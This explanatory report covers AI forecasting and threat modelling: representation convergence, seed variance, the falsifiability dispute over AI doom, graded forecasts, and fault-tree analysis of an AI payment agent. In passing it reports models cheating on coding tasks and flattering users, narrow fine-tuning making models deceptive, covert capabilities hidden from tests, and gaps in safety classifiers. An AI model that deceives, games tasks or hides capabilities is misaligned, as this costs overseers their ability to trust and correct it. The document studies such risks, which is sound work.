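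A later paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), disputes that the Clock and Pizza networks use different methods. The researchers downloaded trained networks from the original study and examined related neurons as a group. The Clock network's neurons formed almost the same flat disc as the Pizza network's, and their activity also depended on the distance between the two numbers. The researchers concluded that both networks use the Pizza method and that the Clock does not arise naturally. A different design, which keeps the two numbers separate at first instead of adding their positions, did produce another shape.

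*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) goes further and describes all these networks as versions of one general method. The method resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number by combining its remainders. For example, if a whole number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. The two rebuttals come from overlapping teams, so neither independently confirms the other.

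Part of this dispute is about the level of detail at which networks are compared. Two networks can combine the same kind of clue but differ in the particular clues and circuits they use, just as two programs can carry out the same search with different code. But the dispute is also factual, because the re-examination of the original networks found similar structure where the first study had reported different structure.

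### Do larger models converge inside?

Many researchers think that the internal workings of larger models converge too. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of real things. In this analogy, a photograph and its caption are both shadows of the same scene.

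A model converts each input into a list of numbers, which researchers call its representation. Different models have lists of different lengths, so Huh and colleagues compare which inputs each model places close together. For each input, they find its k nearest neighbours in both models and count how many appear in both sets:

Overlap = average of (shared neighbours / k)

If each model picks ten neighbours for a photograph and four are the same, the overlap for that photograph is 0.4.

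Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were also more alike. The better a language model predicted text, the more closely its grouping of captions matched vision models' grouping of images. Huh and colleagues suggest that fewer representations work well as the number of tasks grows, and that larger models are more likely to find the best one. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming".

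Recent tests support a narrower claim. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some measures of similarity between models give larger models higher scores by chance, because wider models represent each input with more numbers and deeper models have more layers to search for a good match. The researchers shuffled the inputs to remove any real match and used the remaining scores as a baseline. After this correction, the trend towards a shared overall geometry largely disappeared, but the models still tended to place the same inputs close together.

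The measured overlap also depends on the number of inputs. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) increased the collection from 1,024 image–caption pairs to 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a large collection, a vision model may match a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with one about the same make of car. The overlap held steady when they enlarged the neighbourhoods in proportion to the collection, so the models shared broad categories but not fine distinctions.

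*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that models are becoming more alike in which items they represent as related, both among close neighbours and across the whole collection, but much less so in the exact distances between items. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that these studies reach different conclusions largely because their measures differ in strictness. It reports that You and colleagues' measure for the whole collection mostly repeats information about nearest neighbours, and shows that Gröger and colleagues' correction can remove a trend because of how it handles the search over layers. Whether overall geometry converges therefore remains an open question.

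Models could have similar representations and still use them differently. Usama and Chang found that the similarity between language models was concentrated in the layers that process the input and did not extend to the later steps that produce an answer. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that similar internal structure does not establish that models represent a single underlying reality.

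The results of tools for looking inside models also vary with the random seed. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) retrained one on the same language model with a different seed and found that only 30 percent of the features recurred. The language model had not changed, so a different list of features is not enough to show that two models differ.

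*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the features that recur carry most of the useful information. The others matter little individually, and different seeds seem to divide the same underlying structure in different ways. As with the neighbour measures, the coarser description, here the underlying structure, is more repeatable than the individual features.

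### Forecasts for untested conditions

Models can behave differently even when they start from the same representation, as McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT did. If two models perform equally well on the task they were trained on, a forecaster can reasonably expect both to keep doing so under similar conditions. To expect them to behave alike under new conditions, the forecaster needs further evidence, such as tests under those conditions or knowledge of how the models work.

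Many safety questions are about how a model will behave in new conditions, such as when a user tries to misuse it or when nobody is checking its work. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained models further on the same data with five different seeds. The extra training made the models more harmful in every case, but by different amounts. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. A forecast based on one run would therefore have correctly predicted that harmfulness would rise, but its predicted score could have been noticeably wrong.

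Two versions of a model from the same training run can also differ. Training on a narrow task, such as writing certain kinds of code, sometimes makes a model deceptive or harmful in unrelated conversations. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that this tends to happen late in training, and that stopping earlier can preserve the new skill without the harmful behaviour. The earlier and later versions might look the same on a test of the skill alone.

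Testing more seeds under the new conditions helps, but a few runs cannot rule out uncommon failures. If none of ten independent runs fails, the failure rate could still be as high as about 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Repeating a full training run is also extremely expensive for the largest models, so developers may have only one result and no direct way to tell whether it is typical.

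Agreement among seeds also doesn't rule out a shared flaw. Runs that use the same data and grader can all acquire the same one, as the nine small models did with repeated names. Training a tenth model in the same way would probably reproduce such a flaw, but researchers would find it only if they ran a test that exposed it.

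## Whether outcome forecasts about AI can be tested, and how they have done

Yudkowsky and Soares's main forecast is that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. No such system exists yet. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that there is no way to check the theory behind the forecast. They want the theory to predict something about earlier systems too, and do not demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. They call a theory that makes no such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable".

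Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations that never came up in training, and they rarely catch a model plotting to kill anyone. Barnett and colleagues think the theory should have led us to expect more such cases. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers trained the models to sound friendly, so friendly words reveal little about a model's goals. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

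Yudkowsky and Soares also list bad behaviour that they think their theory predicts, such as models that cheat on coding tasks or flatter their users. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are very human faults, so they are better evidence for human-like drives in AIs than for alien ones.

Both sides are claiming the same observations. An observation favours theory A over theory B only if A made it more probable:

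odds after = odds before × P(observation given A) / P(observation given B)

Suppose theory A says that models have alien goals beneath a friendly surface, and theory B says that their goals are roughly human. If a friendly conversation is 95 percent likely under A and 99 percent likely under B, seeing one lowers the odds of A by only 4 percent. A million friendly conversations are not a million independent pieces of evidence, because the same training produced them all. The coworker is different, since we have long experience of how rarely people poison their colleagues. It is hard to say how much the cheating favours either theory, because neither side gave it a probability in advance.

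Barnett and colleagues' complaint about timing is harder to answer. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee today's language models, or how easy it would be to make them behave in a friendly way, and then declared each surprise compatible with their theory. Commenters on MIRI's strategy make the milder request that MIRI offer some predictions that follow from its theory and not from rival theories. They don't expect it to predict everything that happens before the end.

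### Theories that fix the end but not the path

A forecast of a final outcome is falsifiable in principle, but waiting for the outcome is useless as a test. Yudkowsky and Soares will be wrong if somebody builds a superintelligence with present methods and people go on living. Their forecast is conditional on somebody building one, so years without a superintelligence are not evidence for or against it. If one is built and the forecast comes true, nobody will be left to record the result.

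Critics have made a related complaint that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes many routes to disaster, so refuting one does not refute the others. This does not by itself make a theory untestable. An aeroplane can also fail in many ways, and evidence that one part is sound still lowers the estimated chance of a crash. Engineers can also count crashes over millions of flights, but nobody can do this for superintelligence.

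Some theories predict an outcome without predicting the path to it. Physicists cannot say in which minute an atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is 1 in 2⁶⁰, or less than one in a billion billion. Chemists can often predict the stable products of a reaction more easily than the short-lived substances that form along the way. Because birds fly, Leonardo da Vinci thought that people would too. He was right, although the successful aeroplanes did not flap their wings, and he could not have given a date.

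The critics prefer to compare AI with asteroids and pandemics. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will be next month. Someone who forecasts millions of infections after five months can also say how many to expect after two. For example, 100 cases that double every ten days become 6,400 after 60 days and about 3.3 million after 150. If doctors find only 200 cases on day 60, the forecast is already failing.

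Both of these forecasts come from running a model forward through every intermediate state, which also produces the early predictions. The forecast that Stockfish will win is made without working out the moves, so it would be unreasonable to reject it for lacking a list of them. The critics therefore ask for too much when they expect every outcome forecast to come with early predictions.

But the atom example gives MIRI's argument less support than it first appears to, because physicists know the half-life from watching enormous numbers of similar atoms decay. Likewise, Stockfish has a record of games, and Leonardo had seen birds. In each case, the evidence for the predicted outcome did not depend on knowing how it would come about. It is therefore fair to ask what evidence of this kind supports a theory about superintelligence, even if the theory cannot provide a timetable.

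Some outcome forecasts about AI can be tested. The forecast that training will find ways to exploit a faulty measure has held up for decades. Apollo Research predicts that more varied training favours strategies such as reward-seeking, and researchers can check this on current models. Testing these forecasts does not test the much stronger claim that almost any goal would lead a superintelligence to destroy humanity.

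One commenter on a reposted copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay replies that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems, and that a logical argument is evidence too. The commenter is right that an argument can be evidence, since a valid one gives us as much reason to believe its conclusion as we have to believe its premises. But some of the premises here, such as how often training produces ambitious goals, are about processes that researchers can already study, so it is reasonable to want measurements of them.

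### What a forecaster has to write down

"AI will transform mathematics" is too vague to test. A forecaster has to name a specific outcome, for instance that an AI system will prove or disprove at least one conjecture on a published list, with no person supplying a step. The forecast also needs a deadline, because without one the forecaster can always say that the outcome just hasn't happened yet.

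A probability makes it possible to score the forecast. One common measure is the Brier score:

Score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 70 percent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while one who says 50 percent scores 0.25 either way. One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, but over many forecasts, the events given 70 percent should happen about 70 percent of the time.

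If a forecast is for a distant date, the forecaster should also name intermediate signs. These are useful only if their probabilities differ under rival theories. Both Barnett and colleagues and Yudkowsky and Soares would probably expect next year's models to write better code, so better code would not help decide between their views.

In their 2014 paper on famous AI predictions, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh separate several kinds of claim that people often score the same way. Some predictions give a date for an outcome. Others are scenarios, which describe what would follow if something else happened, or plans, which are claims that a certain approach would produce AI. The rest are general claims about the problems AI would raise. Only the dated predictions can be settled just by waiting. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a scenario in this sense, and instrumental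 convergence is a general claim.

The same paper judged that experts' predictions of when AI would arrive were generally unreliable. More recent forecasts cover narrower results, so they are easier to grade. It helps to grade the predicted result, date and method separately.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

In 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, were arguing about whether AI would improve suddenly or gradually, and they looked for a question on which their predictions differed. They found one in whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. Christiano put the chance at 8 percent, and Yudkowsky put it at 16 percent or more.

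*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) records that Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, reaching gold-medal standard in the last year the forecasts covered. Yudkowsky had given this outcome at least twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who began evenly divided between their views should have moved to about two to one in Yudkowsky's favour.

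Yudkowsky's forecast was only modestly better than Christiano's. On the Brier measure, where lower is better, Christiano scored 0.85 and Yudkowsky scored 0.71 if we treat his "at least 16 percent" as exactly 16 percent. Both scores are poor. Yudkowsky gave only a lower bound, so we don't know how likely he thought the outcome was. The result also did not show that progress is sudden, since Google DeepMind's systems had come within a point of gold a year earlier.

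It also mattered exactly how success was defined, because two similar-sounding definitions had different outcomes in the same contest. Christiano gave only a 4 percent chance to an AI solving the hardest problem of a contest. In 2025, Deep Think got full marks on five problems but failed on the sixth, which was the hardest.

Neither forecaster had committed to a method, which turned out to be wise. In 2021, the best-known version of this challenge required proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Google DeepMind's main system in 2024 wrote its proofs in Lean. A year later, Deep Think wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and human judges marked them. Anyone who had forecast that an AI would win gold using Lean would have correctly predicted the medal but not the method.

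### Too slow on tests, too fast on jobs

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd writes about AI and careers, and had made formal forecasts as a member of an expert panel. Several of the forecasts were about benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems. FrontierMath consists of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming. METR, an evaluation group, estimates the length, in human working time, of the longest tasks that AI agents complete at least 80 percent of the time.

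| Measure | Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's task length | 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of frontier AI companies | $225 billion | OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had expected models to reach 97 percent on FrontierMath in 2030. They nearly reached that score more than three years early, so the forecast was about right on the result but badly wrong on the date. Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks a good rule would have been to assume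 that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

Todd gives two reasons for the slow forecasts. First, AI progress had sped up after 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so many of the forecasts assumed a rate between the old trend and the new one. Second, Todd had thought about scores in terms of points gained rather than doublings. On a curve where scores keep doubling, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20. A forecaster who sees a gain of two points and expects another two will quickly fall behind.

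Some forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on FrontierMath, but others were nearly right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a survey in which the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. That median was higher than the score Todd later predicted for the end of 2026. The surveyed forecasters did worse on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where their median was 20 points too low. The survey is a useful check because it asked about several benchmarks before the results were in, and Epoch AI reported the misses as well as the hits.

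The public predictions on AI Forecast Ledger erred in the opposite direction, by expecting too much too soon. By September 2026 the site had settled five of its 11 forecasts, and only the one about Olympiad gold was correct. The other four wrongly predicted that, by certain dates, AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90 percent of code, become smarter than any human, and join the workforce as agents. The site collects "the loudest public predictions", which are probably bolder than most, so its success rate of one in five doesn't show how well AI forecasters do in general.

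Still, three of the four misses were about work, while the forecasts that proved too slow were mostly about benchmarks. Todd, like most forecasters, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. A benchmark score depends mainly on the model, but a change in how hospitals or companies work also depends on how people use the model, so a forecaster who is right about one may be wrong about the other.

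Detailed stories have sometimes done well. *AI 2027*, a story of very rapid advance, is one of the most accurate forecasts in Todd's comparison. Events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the story. It also predicted that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. These comparisons test only the story's speed and coarser numbers, and a story can get the speed roughly right even if few of its particular events occur.

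### Misjudging the ingredients

Todd's one forecast about method, made in March 2025, was that more pretraining, more reinforcement learning, more time for models to think, and better software around them would all keep improving AI until 2028. So far, all four have. The forecast describes the method quite coarsely and leaves open how much each would contribute.

Outsiders did worse at estimating how much computing power was used to train each model, which AI companies usually keep secret. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Better algorithms had contributed more to the models' performance than outsiders assumed.

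Somebody could therefore have underestimated how capable the models would be while overestimating the computing power that went into them. Both errors can come from relying on a scaling law fitted to older models. Once algorithms improve, the law predicts too little capability from a given amount of computing power, so anyone who uses it to estimate how much computing power a very capable model took will overestimate.

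The mistake matters because some safety proposals rely on the method. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, and worries about international agreements that would work by monitoring large computing clusters. If capable models need less computing power than the agreements assume, developers could train them where nobody is monitoring. One reply notes that Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's models, not all, so the largest may still have used more.

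Kaplan writes about pretraining loss, a measure closer to the result. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that companies set limits based partly on this loss, and not cross one until they could better understand and monitor their models. Loss falls as a model gets better at predicting text, whether the improvement comes from more computing power or a better algorithm, so it could serve as an intermediate sign that doesn't depend on guessing the method. But companies measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code, so two models with the same loss could end up with quite different abilities.

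### The Unique Games proof

In the Unique Games problem, the task is to give each of many points a colour. Some pairs of points have a rule under which the colour of either point determines the colour of the other. If every rule can be obeyed at once, a computer can easily find this out by trying each colour for one point and following the rules from there. The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, implies that if only 99 percent of the rules can be obeyed and there are enough colours, finding a colouring that obeys even 1 percent may be too hard for any efficient method. This assumes, as nearly all specialists do, that NP-hard problems have no efficient solution. If the conjecture is true, the best known approximations for many practical problems are also the best possible.

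An OpenAI model proved it, and the company released the proof on 6 October 2026 along with results on hundreds of other problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years. Proofs in this area usually depend on a code, a way of writing down a choice with enough repetition that checking a few places exposes most errors. For years specialists used one called the long code, and later a short code. According to Moshkovitz, the AI's proof instead uses a new code, built by a strange recursive construction that she called "some alien craziness".

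A specialist asked to describe the proof in advance would almost certainly have got the method wrong. The result was also in doubt, since Aaronson says many of Moshkovitz's colleagues did not believe the conjecture. Anyone forecasting that AI would prove the conjecture, rather than settle it either way, would therefore have been taking a side in a dispute among experts.

Forecasts made before 2026 about AI mathematics covered famous open problems in general rather than this one. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median guess was that AI would not solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize for each, until about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2040. In September 2026, AI solved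 the one about the flow of fluids.

The panel therefore favored the correct answer, but little in its forecast suggested that the event was ten months away. Todd, who had given the event a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027, names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who expected such progress. Gary Marcus, a critic of AI hype, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

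The advance warning about Unique Games was leaked news rather than a forecast. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes how rumours that OpenAI already had a proof reached Dor Minzer, a leading expert on the conjecture, on 11 September. It also describes how three computer scientists hurried to publish their own milestone result before OpenAI announced anything.

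In another result from the same release, the model proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had never been able to rule them out. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that the paper presenting the proof describes its contribution as making two existing methods work together. The result surprised people because mathematicians had expected to get it only as part of a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. An AI's success can be unexpected even when its method is fairly familiar.

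### Counting the failures

Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 open problems to its model, and that the release covered 372 of them, or 9 percent. By the company's count, the model fully solved 63 percent of the 372, or about 6 percent of all the problems posed, so these examples don't show that AI now solves whatever problem people give it. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14.

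These attempts also took little effort. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. More effort would presumably have solved more problems, so the 9 percent applies to this procedure and is not a limit on what the model can do. OpenAI had given a success rate of 45 percent in an earlier announcement.

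A 9 percent success rate can still support a very confident forecast if the forecast doesn't name which problem will be solved, just as the knowledgeable agent with fifty unpromising options almost always had one that worked. If the chances were independent, a model would solve at least one of 50 such problems about 99 percent of the time. The true figure would be lower, since many of the problems may need the same missing idea, but a forecast of at least one success would still be much more likely to be right than one that named the problem.

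Often nobody outside an AI company knows how many of its attempts failed. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had solved ten long-standing problems for less than $2,000 each, Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. Ten successes in ten attempts would justify a very different forecast from ten in a thousand.

Fixing the list of problems in advance makes failures as visible as successes. In June 2026, researchers gave AI models ten research-level problems in the second round of a test called First Proof. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model solved six or seven. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Burnham) describes a larger test of 68 questions from the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one within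 a fixed budget, and Lean checks the proofs. Forecasters can record how many they expect it to solve by a given date.

The dispute about AI's goals would benefit from something similar. Before a company trains its next model, Barnett and colleagues could agree with Yudkowsky and Soares on a list of behaviours to test for, and each side could give every item a probability. The results would show which side better understands the systems that come before a superintelligence, though they would not settle what a superintelligence would do. Neither side could reinterpret its theory after seeing the results.

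## Threat models that start from outcomes and threat models that start from pathways

A company that lets an AI agent pay its bills has to choose safeguards before it knows how the agent will go wrong. It needs a threat model, which is a description of the harm it fears, where that harm could come from, and how it could happen. The company can start from the harm and ask what could cause it, or start from the parts of the system and ask what happens if each one fails.

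Safety engineers have started from both outcomes and pathways for decades. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), written for NASA, describes a method for each. Fault-tree analysis works back from an undesired event to its causes, while failure mode and effects analysis works forward from the failure of each part to its consequences. Early in the Apollo programme, NASA calculated the chance of getting astronauts to the moon and back. The answer was so discouragingly low that the agency stopped making such calculations and relied on failure mode and effects analysis and similar methods until the Challenger accident in 1986.

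### Working back from the harm

Suppose a small firm's agent reads emailed invoices and pays them from the firm's bank account. The firm is afraid that the agent will send money it should not. A fault tree needs a more exact description, such as "in one day, more than $10,000 leaves the account that the firm did not owe". Engineers call this the top event. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that analysts define it wrongly surprisingly often, which makes the rest of the analysis wrong too.

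The analyst then looks for the immediate causes before the original one. If no water comes out of a tap, either the tap is blocked or no water is reaching it. The water company may have turned off the supply, but the analyst gets to that possibility only by following the pipe back one valve at a time, because small steps make it harder to skip a cause.

A wrong payment leaves the firm's account only if the agent sends a wrong order and the bank carries it out, so the analyst joins these two events with an AND gate. The order may be wrong because it names the wrong payee or the wrong amount, or because the firm has already paid. Any one of these is enough, so the analyst joins them with an OR gate. The analyst then breaks each of them into its own causes, and continues until more detail would no longer help.

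The firm can use a finished tree to list the smallest combinations of events that would cause the harm, and the smallest sets of events it would have to prevent to be sure of avoiding the harm. One set in the second list contains a single event, the bank carrying out more than $10,000 of the agent's orders in a day. This event is a shared bottleneck, because every route to the harm goes through it. Another set in that list contains every possible cause of a wrong order, and could have dozens of members.

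A fault tree can still leave out a cause, because it covers only "the faults that are assessed to be realistic by the analyst", as Stamatelatos and colleagues put it. It also includes only causes of the top event the analyst chose, so a complete tree for wrong payments would not help the firm notice that its agent might email the account details to a stranger.

### Working forward from each part

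In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers list a system's parts, the ways each can fail, how often each failure happens and what it does to the system. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of two amplifiers connected so that either can do the job alone. Each fails one time in 1,000. In 90 percent of failures, the amplifier stops passing the signal, which is harmless while the other one works. The remaining 10 percent are short circuits, which stop the whole system, and other faults that the analyst cautiously treats as equally serious. The chance that a single failure stops the system is therefore about 2 in 10,000.

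This method considers one failure at a time, so it leaves out the chance that both amplifiers stop passing the signal. If the failures are independent, that chance is less than one in a million and hardly matters. But if a manufacturing defect always disabled both amplifiers together (a common-cause failure), the chance would be about 9 in 10,000, more than four times the total from single failures.

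The firm could make the same mistake by adding a second AI model to check the first. Suppose each model wrongly accepts one forged invoice in ten. If their errors were independent, only one forgery in 100 would get past both. But Kim and colleagues found that language models often make the same errors. If the same forgeries fooled both models, one in ten would still get through, and the second model would add nothing. An analyst who considered each model separately would miss this.

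Working forward can also reveal failures that nobody had connected with the harm. For example, the agent's payment tool might send the money but lose its connection before confirming the payment, so the agent would try again and pay twice. A manager worried about fraud might never think of a network fault. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend using both methods, since working back keeps attention on the harm and working forward helps make the coverage broad enough. They also warn that failure-mode analysis can turn into form-filling.

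### Safeguards for one route and for every route

To protect itself, the firm could install software that recognises invoices the firm has already paid, or let the agent pay only suppliers on an approved list. It could ask the bank to refuse any payment that would take the day's total above $10,000. An employee could also check the account balance each evening against the firm's own purchase records.

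| Route | Duplicate detector | Approved suppliers | Daily cap | Evening balance check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays the same invoice twice | Prevents | No effect | Limits the loss | Reveals |
| Stranger sends a forged invoice | No effect | Prevents | Limits the loss | Reveals |
| Agent misreads a decimal point | No effect | No effect | Limits the loss | Reveals |
| A route nobody has listed | Unknown | Unknown | Limits the loss | Reveals |

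The cap and the balance check cover all four rows because they do not depend on why the payment was wrong. With the cap alone, the agent could send $9,000 to the wrong people every day for a week, and the firm would lose $63,000 without the top event occurring. The balance check would reveal the problem on the first evening.

The cap is useless if the agent has permission to change it. The balance check reveals a forged invoice only if the purchase records are separate from the agent's own, because an agent that believed the invoice would have recorded it as a genuine debt. Neither safeguard covers a payment from a different account, which an employee might make if the agent mistakenly reported a bill as overdue. An analyst who claims that a safeguard covers every route therefore has to say which accounts and people the analysis includes.

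### The cost of a detailed story

The firm's managers might find it easier to prepare for a story than for a fault tree. In one such story, a fraudster sends an invoice that imitates a regular supplier's, and the agent pays it. Suppose the chance that a forged invoice arrives this year is 50 percent, the chance that it convincingly imitates a regular supplier is 20 percent, the chance that the agent then accepts it is 10 percent, and the chance that it is for more than $10,000 is 50 percent. The probability of the whole story is:

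0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005

That is half a percent. Adding the detail that the agent pays on a Friday lowers the probability to about a tenth of a percent, although the detail may make the story easier to picture.

People often judge a detailed story to be more likely than the outcome it ends in. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. Some of the forecasters read a version in which the Soviet Union also invaded Poland. They gave the two events together a higher probability than the others gave a break for any reason. This cannot be right, because an invasion was only one of the ways a break could happen.

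In a fault tree, a pathway is a series of events joined by AND, and the outcome is all the possible pathways joined by OR. There can be very many pathways. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, a full risk assessment of the Space Shuttle can include tens of thousands of accident sequences.

Suppose there are 40 independent routes to the firm's top event, each with a half-percent chance of occurring this year. The chance that at least one occurs is 18 percent. If the managers think of 15 routes and close them all, the other 25 still leave a 12 percent chance, so the managers have removed only about a third of the risk.

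A daily cap would do much better in this example, leaving a risk of about 1.8 percent even if the firm had a 10 percent chance of setting it up wrongly and not noticing all year. But if the cap failed, it would fail for all 40 routes at once. AI companies can have similar failures. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's report, describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous material. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and disclosing it meant revising one of its past judgements about chemical and biological risks.

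Detailed stories are still useful for testing whether a particular safeguard would work. Someone who works through the forged-invoice story may discover that nobody at the firm is responsible for checking a supplier's new bank details. But managers go wrong when they treat the story as the threat itself and spend everything on preventing that one version.

### Scenarios and thresholds in current practice

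The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act, combines the two approaches. Under its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), developers of the most capable models start from four broad harms: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over AI. For each, they then write scenarios of how a model could cause the harm. They decide for themselves how many scenarios are appropriate and how detailed to make them.

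CSET, a technology and security research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as guidance on testing models against "a range of foreseeable harms". But a developer could test every scenario it had foreseen and still miss the one that happens. Other parts of the code reduce this problem. METR's (2025) outline safety framework, which is based on the code, includes safety margins and open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, neither of which requires anyone to have foreseen the particular scenario.

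Many developers also set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards or closer review. Anthropic has one for automating AI research and another for developing new biological and chemical weapons. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework distinguishes between abilities that would make existing routes to severe harm easier and abilities that would create new ones.

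A threshold can cover routes that nobody has described. If every way of making a new biological weapon with a model's help requires a certain level of skill from the model, that skill is a shared bottleneck, and the developer can measure it without listing the ways. But this works only if somebody can measure the skill, and measurement is getting harder. According to the commentary on Anthropic's report, the company's best task-based tests of AI research ability have saturated, meaning models score so close to the maximum that the tests can no longer measure how much they have improved.

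Outsiders could not confirm that Anthropic's models were below the threshold for AI research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's February report, concludes that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether its models were below the threshold. METR had much more access for the next report, in August. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low in July, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

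People also disagree about what a company should do when it cannot show that a model is safe enough. The third version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own in that situation. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic now promises only to make a good argument and also decides what counts as one. His *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) summarises the reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Mowshowitz accepts that nobody knows in advance where all the red lines should be, but thinks it a bad sign if a company cannot name any. Outsiders can see whether a company has crossed a fixed line, even if the line is in the wrong place.

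### Why METR agreed with a case it found weak

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines outcomes and pathways in a single argument. Its section on misalignment, meaning AI systems with aims their developers did not intend, lists specific pathways to catastrophe and assesses the risk from each. It also makes broader claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (abilities they do not reveal in tests) and that the company's threat modelling is sufficient.

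These two claims matter most for pathways that are not on the list. Overlooking some pathways would matter little if the models were unable to cause a catastrophe by any pathway. Otherwise, Anthropic would need a nearly complete list, or safeguards that also worked against the pathways it had missed. Anthropic acknowledges, among other limitations of its argument, that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models get larger.

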